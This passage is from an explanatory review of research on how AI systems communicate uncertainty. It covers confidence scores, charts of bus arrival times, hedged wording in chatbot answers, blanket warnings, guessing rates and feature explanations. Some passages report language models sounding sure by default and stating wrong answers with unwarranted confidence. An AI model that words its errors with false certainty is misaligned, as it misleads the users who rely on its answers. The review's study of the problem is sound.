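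What people know also affects how they can use a score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested this in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), using a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from it was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in each of the three main groups, but the researchers controlled which cards players saw. In one group, among piles with the same AI score, the cards shown made piles with more red cards look as if they had fewer, so a player who combined the score with what she had seen would go wrong.

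The score was more useful in the other two groups, where the visible cards were a better guide. When players in those groups started with the worse guess, they switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the misleading group did. The researchers also adjusted the AI's score to account for players' own confidence, which improved results in the misleading group by about two points. A calibrated score can therefore be hard to use if it doesn't fit what the person already believes. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical proof that a good fit also lets people learn the best decision rule faster. Every player in the game saw a score, so the results can't show how players would have done without one.

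Even when an adviser's confidence is informative, people tend to give it too little weight. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, asked 46 people to estimate which way a cloud of dots was moving. Participants then saw the estimate and confidence of one of seven simulated advisers and gave a final answer, which could lie anywhere between the two estimates. One adviser was only as accurate as the participant, but its confidence was a very good guide to when it was right. With this adviser, participants' accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, but a statistical model that used the same information optimally scored 8 points higher than they did.

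Some of the improvement may have come from averaging two estimates, since no group worked without seeing the adviser's confidence. Participants adjusted far too little when the adviser's confidence rose or fell from one case to the next. They were also swayed by advisers who were generally more confident, even when those advisers were no more accurate. In a second experiment, 43 other people were told exactly how accurate and well calibrated they and each adviser were, but they made the same errors.

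## Showing uncertainty in charts, colours and sizes

A confidence score suits a question such as whether a mammogram shows cancer, but many AI systems predict a quantity, such as how many nurses a ward will need or when a bus will come. In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) imagine a commuter whose app predicts a bus in five minutes. She goes to buy a coffee, misses the bus when it comes after two minutes, and is late for a meeting. She needed to know how early the bus might come, so a confidence score of 70% would not have helped her much.

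A chart can show a distribution, which is all the likely arrival times and how probable each one is. A commuter can then choose her own level of risk, perhaps leaving very early for a meeting but allowing less time when she is seeing friends.

### The main forms

| Form | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Interval | A bar or band covers the range where the value should fall with a fixed probability, such as 95% |
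| Density plot | A curve is higher above more likely values; a violin plot mirrors the curve, so likely values are where it is widest |
| Cumulative plot | The height at each time gives the chance that the bus has still to come |
| Quantile dot plot | Each dot stands for an equal share of the probability |
| Colour scale | Different shades mark more and less likely outcomes |
| Transparency or blur | Fainter or fuzzier marks are less certain |
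| Size | Thicker or larger marks are more likely |

Charts commonly show uncertainty as an interval, but the designer chooses the interval's probability. A commuter can't tell from a 95% interval which departure gives her an 80% chance of catching the bus. Kay and colleagues add that error bars, the thin lines that mark intervals on many charts, can represent several different statistical quantities, and readers may not know which.

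Colour, transparency and size take up almost no extra space, so a designer can use them to show uncertainty on every square of a game board or every state on a map. However, they allow only rough comparisons. A reader can see that one arrow is thicker than another, but not that the probabilities are 60% and 45%.

### Counting dots at the bus stop

Kay and colleagues surveyed 172 users of OneBusAway, an app that gave a single predicted time for each bus. Some said they had put off leaving home because the app predicted a delay, but the bus then came on time. Many wanted to know how likely a prediction was to change.

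The researchers then designed the quantile dot plot. To draw one with 20 dots, a program divides the possible arrival times into 20 slices, each with a 5% chance, and places one dot for each slice along a timeline. Dots close together form a stack, so the plot is tallest where the bus is most likely to arrive. If two dots lie to the left of the eight-minute mark, the bus has a 10% chance of coming in the first eight minutes. Someone who can accept missing one bus in ten can therefore reach the stop at eight minutes.

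In an online test, 541 people estimated probabilities from four displays: dot plots with 20 and 100 dots, a density plot, and a plot with stripes instead of dots. Their estimates were about 1.15 times more precise with 20 dots than with the density plot, a gain of one to three percentage points. The 100-dot plot was no better than the density plot, perhaps because people didn't want to count so many dots. People also felt most confident with 20 dots, and that was the only display where more confident people tended to make smaller errors, though the link was weak.

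People may read a probability correctly and still act on it badly, so *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested people's decisions. Each of 408 participants got one type of display and one scenario, and chose up to 40 times when to arrive at a bus stop. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for each minute of television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. The coins counted towards a cash bonus. After each choice, participants saw when the bus had come and what they had won or lost.

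With these rewards, the best time to reach the stop depends on how likely the bus is to come unusually early, which a single predicted time doesn't show. An extra minute at home is worth 22 coins more than a minute at the stop. But if the bus comes during that minute and the next one is 20 minutes behind, the participant loses 280 coins' worth of brunch and another 280 for waiting. Staying at home is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of the bus coming in that minute is below about 4%.

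The researchers compared the average payoff of each choice with the best possible one. By the last round, people with 50-dot plots reached 97% of the best payoff, five percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time, and their choices were more consistent. Cumulative plots did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had thought them hard for the public to read. Written probabilities were less reliable. Some people were given the time at which the bus had an 85% chance of still being on its way, and they learned little over the 40 rounds. Versions that used 60% or 99% worked better.

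This is good evidence that showing uncertainty can improve decisions, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The simulated buses followed the displayed probabilities exactly, and participants could learn from dozens of results. They also had no forecast of their own to weigh against the app's.

### Arrows, colours and trust in three games

In *Trusting AI*, Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025) studied trust more directly. They asked 147 people to choose moves in nine still scenes from three games. Participants saw each scene first with a binary prediction and then with a continuous display of uncertainty. Each time, they chose a move and used ten-point scales to rate their trust in the AI and their confidence in the move.

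- In four Pac-Man scenes, the player had to escape ghosts in a maze. The binary version had an arrow along a ghost's most likely path. The continuous version had up to four arrows, with thicker ones for likelier paths.
- In three football scenes, the player aimed a penalty. Two shades of green separated good targets from bad ones in the binary version, and the continuous version used several shades.
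- In two Minesweeper scenes, the player had to avoid hidden mines. Two colours marked squares as safe or dangerous, and in the continuous version the less certain squares were fainter.

Trust rose for 70 of the 147 people (48%). The researchers counted the other 77 as having lost trust, although some of their ratings seem to have stayed the same. Trust rose for 58% of the 43 people with negative attitudes to AI, compared with 43% of the 104 people with positive attitudes. On a ten-point scale, the average rise was 0.39 points in the negative group and 0.05 in the positive group. This difference was statistically significant, but even the larger rise is small.

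It is also unclear whether the negative group disliked AI. Participants rated their agreement with favourable and unfavourable statements about it. Under the rule the paper describes, people counted as positive if their score on the favourable statements was higher than their reversed score on the unfavourable ones. A high reversed score means that someone disagrees with criticism of AI, so a person who mildly agreed with the praise and strongly rejected the criticism would count as negative. In a separate analysis using an overall attitude score, the researchers found the opposite pattern, with trust more likely to rise among people who viewed AI favourably.

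Size affected trust the most. Trust rose by 1.00 point with arrow size and 0.37 with shades of green, and fell by 0.02 with transparency. Only the difference between size and transparency was statistically significant. These figures appear to be totals for each game, because their sum is nine times the average change per scene. Dividing each total by the number of scenes in that game gives changes of about 0.25, 0.12 and −0.01 per scene.

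Each cue also appeared in only one game, so its effect can't be separated from the game's. The version with thick arrows showed up to three paths that the binary version left out, and players may have valued those paths more than the arrows' thickness. The shades of green changed players' moves far more often than the arrows did (56% against 24%), but the arrows raised trust more.

The study's design can't distinguish higher trust from better-placed trust. The researchers told participants that an AI had produced the predictions, but people had made them all up. The researchers had no record of which predictions were right or wrong to compare with the arrows or the ratings, and they did not score the moves. To show that trust was better placed, they would have needed predictions of known accuracy and a larger rise in trust for the reliable ones. Participants also always saw the continuous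 display second, so some of the change may have come from seeing the same scene again.

### A display people trust and a display they use well

An experiment at Arizona State University measured both trust and reliance. In *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to predict how applicants to graduate school would rank. For each applicant, participants could adopt a statistical model's prediction or enter their own. The prediction appeared alone, with a violin plot, or with a row of question marks, where more gold marks meant more uncertainty. The researchers ran the experiment with 50 people, then repeated it with 27 other people and a new set of applicants. The table gives the share of cases in which people adopted the model's prediction.

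| Display | First group, low uncertainty | First group, high uncertainty | Second group, low uncertainty | Second group, high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 59% | 58% | 56% | 38% |
| Violin plot | 65% | 53% | 69% | 44% |
| Question marks | 74% | 52% | 70% | 30% |

When uncertainty was low, people in both groups adopted the model's prediction significantly more often if a display showed them this. When uncertainty was high, the displays had no clear effect overall. Question marks produced the widest gap in adoption between low and high uncertainty in both groups, which means people's behaviour followed the model's uncertainty most closely with that display. However, people gave the model higher trust ratings when they saw the violin plot, so a company that chose its display by questionnaire would probably have picked the less useful one.

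Neither display made people's final predictions significantly more accurate than the prediction alone did. Participants had to pass a quiz on the task and the displays, and about a third of those who started failed it, so the general public might use the displays less well.

Simple symbols can also leave out information that people need. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people choose replies to customers' emails. A simulated AI ranked eight possible replies and marked each with either a decimal number or a traffic light. It ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second for two of the ten emails.

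In one of these emails, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and the right one 0.24. The traffic lights showed the wrong reply as yellow and the right one as red, which made the right reply look like a bad choice. With decimals, 51 of 53 people answered correctly, compared with 43 of 51 with traffic lights. In the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both replies got a yellow light. Here, 45 of 51 people answered correctly with traffic lights, compared with 35 of 53 with decimals. The equal colours may have prompted people to compare the replies themselves, while the decimals still showed one reply scoring higher.

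Two emails are too few to show which format is better, especially as the groups also differed on an email where the AI was right, and the researchers could not explain that difference. Everyone saw some sign of uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than showing no uncertainty. But it does show that the cut-off between two colours can matter more than the choice between colours and numbers.

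### Noisy data and gaps in what the model knows

An AI's prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from randomness in what the AI predicts. Two people of the same age and health may have very different medical bills next year because one of them breaks a leg, and no amount of training data would let the AI predict the accident. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from gaps in what the AI has learned. If most of its training data came from young customers, it may predict older customers' bills badly, and more data about them would help.

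The source of the uncertainty should affect whether a person overrules the AI. Someone who has worked with older customers may know things that the model doesn't. But she can't foresee an accident like a broken leg any better than the AI can, so when the uncertainty comes from such events, even a very uncertain prediction may be the best one available.

In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) tested both kinds of uncertainty with 240 people who predicted health insurance costs. People relied less on the AI when they saw either kind. Their reliance fell more with data uncertainty, even though people usually have less reason to think they can do better in that case. Perhaps they took randomness in the data as a sign that the prediction was worthless. They were still slightly more satisfied with the system and found it more useful when it disclosed its uncertainty.

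Showing uncertainty also lowered trust in a study of data maps that did not involve AI advice. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) showed 161 people maps of the United States on topics such as crime and housing. Each state had a circle, and in some versions blurrier circles marked less reliable data. Trust fell as the blur increased, but people trusted maps with mostly low uncertainty about as much as maps with none. Readers doubted the accuracy of the data more than the honesty of the mapmaker.

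In ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026), Srivastava says mapmakers face a dilemma because, if showing uncertainty reduces trust, "there's no reward for including it". That is true if the aim is to be trusted, but the lower ratings may be an improvement. Readers should trust a map less when its data are poor, and those who saw sharp circles had no way of knowing that they should.

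### What hospital staff asked for

Professionals may find these displays no easier than the public does. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 staff at a German hospital, most of whom drew up shift plans. The tool predicted how much care patients would need over the next 30 days and how many staff would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a line, and another added a shaded band, wider on less certain days.

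Participants were good at finding days that needed action but poor at finding the most and least certain days. Many looked at the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even when a note explained how to read it. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 without the band and 3.94 with it, but their trust ratings did not change significantly. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but these planners had often misread which days were uncertain.

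Several participants commented on what the display was for. One wanted "a simple line" that showed trends, and another asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" One would use it to plan spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict. Nine participants wanted reasons for the forecasts, such as why absences were expected to rise on a particular date. One thought the band would be most useful to new planners.

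Rollwagen and colleagues recommend coloured risk categories or written warnings, worked examples, and suggestions for what to do on uncertain days. Coloured categories could cause the same problem as the traffic lights, since two days just either side of a cut-off would look very different. They also suggest showing details only on request, which would let a planner see how close a day was to the cut-off. They tested only shaded bands at one hospital, so these recommendations still need testing.

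### Why the results disagree

The mix of easy and hard cases could explain why showing uncertainty sometimes raises reliance and sometimes lowers it. In the first Arizona group, question marks raised adoption of the model's predictions by 15 percentage points when uncertainty was low and lowered it by 6 when uncertainty was high. If people responded the same way to a set in which 80% of the cases had low uncertainty, average adoption would rise by about 11 points. If only 20% did, it would fall by about 2. Two teams could therefore test the same display on similar people and report opposite effects. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers, found that the effect of showing ranges on trust and reliance also depended on the display's design, although the researchers had expected ranges to lower both.

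The baseline matters because people have expectations of an AI or a map before they see any uncertainty. A sharp circle on a map suggests no doubt, so blurring it can only add doubt. In the Pac-Man scenes, the binary version hid some of the ghosts' possible paths, so the continuous version gave players useful information as well as a reason for doubt. Reyes and colleagues also told participants that the predictions were about as reliable as weather forecasts or film recommendations. People who expected less reliability than that had more room to be pleasantly surprised.

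Some results seem to conflict only because the researchers measured different things. A commuter who sees a dot plot may trust the predicted time less and so leave home earlier. On a questionnaire, her answers would look like a loss of trust, but leaving earlier could earn her more coins in the bus experiment. Of these studies, only the bus experiment found that people who saw uncertainty made better decisions than people who saw none.

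The task may explain part of that success. Missing the bus was far worse than waiting for it, so a small chance of an early bus could change the best decision even for someone who fully believed the forecast. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income task, both kinds of mistake were equally bad, so the confidence score could change the best answer only for someone who sometimes knew better than the AI. Breast screening is more like catching a bus, because missing a cancer is usually worse than calling a healthy woman back. If an AI labels an examination normal but gives a 10% chance of cancer, that figure could justify more tests even if the radiologist sees nothing that the AI missed.

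## Uncertainty expressed in words by language models

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together usually gets a few sentences back, with no score or chart. Any doubt appears in phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "it's unclear", which researchers call hedges.

### Why wording is a different signal from a score

A classifier calculates a score for every case on the same scale. A language model writes a hedge the way it writes everything else, by choosing words that are likely to come next. An answer without a hedge may therefore be well founded, or it may be a guess written in the same fluent style.

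The model does calculate something closer to a score, because it assigns a probability to each possible next word. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to measure how confident models were. For a multiple-choice question, they compared the probabilities that the model would write A, B, C or D. Chatbots don't normally show users these numbers.

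The uncertainty a language model expresses in words need not match its numerical confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had a model explain the same answer several times, instructing it to say it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, the model correctly answered that they have the same velocity afterward. When instructed to express doubt, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

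The researchers suggest two reasons chatbots sound sure by default, though they tested neither. One is that developers train chatbots on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely text to follow is an explanation that supports it.

These phrases strongly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm entirely sure it's". They relied on it 68% of the time when it began with "I would answer it's", which expresses neither doubt nor certainty. Small differences between phrases mean little, because the percentages are all multiples of four, presumably because only about 25 people judged each phrase.

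### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to judge answers from three language models, all now several generations old. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

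People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' hidden probabilities. Much of the information about which answers were likely to be wrong therefore did not reach readers.

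In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. People gave lower estimates when the model expressed doubt. They also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, even though the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Designing a chatbot to give long explanations may therefore raise people's confidence in its mistakes.

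The researchers then examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Each person had seen a mixture of phrases, some of which happened to fit the hidden probability, so the researchers analyzed only those cases instead of building a new chatbot. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. People might do better still with a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence, because they could learn that its hedges were reliable.

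However, matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer, but most knew too little about the subjects to give a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

### Hedges in answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any source, including a web search. Most participants also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot and chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly four.

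One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one.

| Group | Final answers that matched the AI's | Final answers that were right |
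|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The experiment did not find a significant difference in accuracy between the two kinds of hedge, so it is only weak evidence that first-person hedges work better.

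People did interpret the two forms differently. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's own limitations (21% compared with 7%). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often thought the question was hard or the sources were conflicting or unreliable. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear" may suggest that nobody knows, which gives the user less reason to look elsewhere. People were also less willing to use the AI in future if it hedged in the first person, although their beliefs about its competence and honesty barely changed.

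Surprisingly, random hedges helped even though they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. The first-person group was right 75.7% of the time on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones, not a significant difference. Even on unhedged answers, this group did almost ten percentage points better than the group that never saw a hedge. The most likely explanation is that a few hedges made people more careful with every answer.

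Being careful helped participants in this experiment because the AI was wrong half the time and they could find better answers themselves. Participants without an AI reported using a web search for 93% of questions, compared with 19% among those who saw unhedged answers.

### Why the results differ

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite Kim and colleagues' experiment as one in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. That is true when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within a group, which shows whether a hedge helps with the answer it is attached to. But the comparison between groups, which shows whether people do better with an AI that sometimes hedges, found that people who saw first-person hedges were more accurate by nine points.

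Even the comparison between groups might have come out differently with a more accurate AI. Kim and colleagues found that a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that is a net gain of about 2.7 points. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, a first-person hedge added at random would lower their accuracy by about 2 points. An impersonal hedge would lower it by about 9, because it led more people away from right answers.

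These estimates come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, hedges placed at random do more harm as models improve, because more of them are attached to correct answers.

Accuracy therefore depends on what people do after they doubt an answer. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, while Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly had only their own limited knowledge. Confidence scores have the same limitation. They did not improve decisions in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment, where people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

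### Hedges aimed at errors

Poelitz and colleagues tested what happens when hedges do mark errors. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which of 24 similar pieces to place, without seeing the pieces. "Place the pink spiral piece" is ambiguous if two pieces fit that description. The researchers call the resulting doubt referential uncertainty.

In the recordings, the AI often just repeated the instruction and reported that it had placed the piece. The researchers showed 210 people some of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move. Only 36% of the moves were right. The five groups saw the same moves but different information about them:

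| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own doubt | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges to the wrong moves helped further, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board. But placing these hedges required the researchers to know which moves were wrong, information that no real system has, so the result shows roughly how much good hedges could achieve.

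In a more realistic version, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its estimates were spread over many pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, hedging at random would have done nearly as well. The hedges seem to have put people off right moves in particular. People accepted 49% of the right moves that were hedged, compared with 87% among people who saw only the description.

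Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. People who saw them discriminated less well than people who saw only descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence is firmer that poorly aimed hedges worked much worse than well-aimed ones, although people thought the AI sounded equally unsure in both cases.

A further test suggests why the model's uncertainty was such a poor guide. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, models made many more errors but reported only slightly more uncertainty. A model often chose a wrong piece with almost as much confidence as it had given the right one, rather than dividing its confidence among the similar pieces. A hedge based on that confidence will not warn people about mistakes they might have corrected.

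The models also rarely expressed doubt without help. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 hedged in fewer than 1% of cases. GPT-5 asked a clarifying question after 16.7% of instructions when it saw the pieces as images, and the other two asked less often.

### Warnings that apply to every answer

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" beneath the conversation. The line is accurate, but it appears under every answer, so it can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. At most, it could make them more careful in general.

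Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings work better for health questions. They randomly assigned 500 people to see either the standard one-line warning or one of four sets of cards. Each card described a risk of language models and gave an example of a bad reply. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and some sets also explained the features of language models that cause them. Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

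Average trust was 3.13 on a five-point scale with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards, and explaining the causes made no significant difference. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

The researchers had hoped that people would also feel more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, but average confidence did not differ significantly between the standard line (3.97) and the cards (3.85). Many participants wrote that they should check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how. One already knew that chatbots were not always accurate, but did not know "how convincingly it could be presented as facts".

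The effect also depended on how much people already knew about language models. Among those who saw only the standard line, the people who knew least trusted the models most and felt surest about when to rely on them. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people, which may be an improvement. But Zhou and colleagues measured only attitudes and didn't require participants to accept or reject any advice, so the experiment can't show whether the cards would have led to better decisions.

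### How often current models decline to answer

A model can also say that it doesn't know and give no answer, which leaves the user with nothing wrong to follow. One test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

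Developers can lower the rate considerably. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs the test, reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra still guessed on about half of the questions it could not answer correctly.

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the test's questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That ranking counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show how often the model guessed on the rest.

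A model with a low guessing rate can still get a large share of its answers wrong. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its guessing rate is 50%, and a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. Another gets 10 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 81. Its guessing rate is only 10%, but almost half of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that declines every question would have a guessing rate of 0%. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

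The rate also doesn't measure how confidently a model words its answers. A model that usually declines questions it can't answer correctly may still state its remaining errors with complete confidence.

### What a hedge must do to help

A hedge gives the user information about an answer only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user accepts every unhedged answer and looks up every hedged one. She finds the right answer in 70% of her lookups, whether or not the chatbot was right.

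| Where the hedges fall | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| At random | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 64 + 14 = 78 |
| Mostly on errors | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 72 + 14 = 86 |
| On every answer | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 70 |

In both the second and third rows, the chatbot hedges 20 times and the user reacts the same way, but she loses two right answers in one row and gains six in the other.

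Looking up a hedged answer is worthwhile only if the chatbot is right on fewer than 70% of the answers it hedges. In this example, that means it has to be about 1.7 times as likely to hedge on a wrong answer as on a right one. If the chatbot were right on 95% of all answers, it would have to be about eight times as likely, because there would be many more right answers for each wrong one.

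## Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

A hedge can mark an answer as doubtful because other answers come without one. But an explanation usually accompanies every answer, so it can help people reject wrong advice only if they notice that explanations of wrong answers look worse than explanations of right ones.

### The main kinds of explanation

Suppose an AI predicts that a married woman with a university degree earns more than $50,000 a year. An interface could explain this in several ways:

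| Kind | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How far each fact raised or lowered the prediction | The degree added 30 points and the marriage 25 |
| Similar examples | Past cases like this one, with their outcomes | Two other married graduates, both with high incomes |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would lead to a different answer | Without the degree, the AI would have predicted a low income |
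| Rule | Facts that are enough to settle the AI's answer | The AI predicts a high income for married graduates of any age |
| Written argument | Reasons in ordinary sentences | A paragraph on why graduates tend to earn more |

For text inputs, feature attribution usually highlights words. A counterfactual explanation describes only how the AI's prediction would change if the input were different. For example, changing "married" to "divorced" might reverse the AI's prediction about a woman's salary, but a divorce would not lower her salary.

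Chatbots have made written arguments the most familiar kind of explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such an argument supports the answer but does not necessarily describe how the model reached it.

### Shapley values, step by step

One common way to calculate feature attributions comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. Lundberg and Lee later applied his method to AI in SHAP, which treats the facts about a case as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

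The calculation needs to know what the AI would predict if it had only some of the facts. Most AI systems can't leave a fact blank, so the program fills the gap with values from other people in the data and averages the predictions. Suppose this gives the following chances of a high income:

- 25% if the AI knows nothing about the woman
- 45% if it knows only that she has a degree
- 40% if it knows only that she is married
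- 80% if it knows both

The program then reveals the facts one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The changes depend on the order, so the program averages each fact's change over every possible order.

| Order | Change from the degree | Change from the marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Degree first | 25% to 45%: +20 | 45% to 80%: +35 |
| Marriage first | 40% to 80%: +40 | 25% to 40%: +15 |
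| Average (Shapley value) | +30 | +25 |

In general, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the AI is given only the features in the set *S*, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features it is always ½, as in the table.

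Eight features give 256 sets to consider, and a 100-word review gives more than 10³⁰, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

The two values add up to 55 points, the difference between 25% and 80%. They account for the whole prediction but don't show whether it is right. If another married graduate earns only $30,000, this AI still gives her an 80% chance of a high income, and her chart looks identical.

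### How an explanation might expose a mistake

An explanation can sometimes reveal an AI's mistake. Suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights "brilliant" in the sentence "The trailer was brilliant, which is more than I can say for the film." A reader can see at once what went wrong. According to Bansal and colleagues, the hope behind explanations is that people will become sceptical when an explanation doesn't make sense.

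A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia had learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk, and an explanation of the model led medical experts to suspect an error. Those experts were examining an explanation of the whole model. A local explanation has to reveal a mistake in one particular case, often to someone who has only a few seconds to look at it.

Explanations also fail to help people spot wrong answers if those answers come with sensible reasons, as in the example of the graduate who earns $30,000. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's small second experiment, the main reason given for a prediction usually looked sensible whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

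### When following the AI is enough to score higher

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations worked. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had made up the fake ones. Each group of 80 workers got a different kind of help.

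| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting words raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. However, the AI was right 87% of the time, while people alone did little better than chance, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

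People who saw the highlights followed the AI's verdict 78.7% of the time. The AI was right 87% of the time, so if they had chosen at random which verdicts to follow, they would have scored about 71% (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13). They scored 72.5%, so nearly all of their success came from following the AI often rather than from knowing when not to.

### An AI no better than the people it advised

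Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment in which people could not succeed just by following the AI more often. They recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk. Of these, 566 judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, 552 did the same with book reviews, and 508 answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each group.

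The researchers chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the AI got 84% of them right. In pilot tests, people alone had scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. On the 20 LSAT questions, the AI scored 65%, close to the 67% that people scored in a pilot. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so following the AI every time would not earn it.

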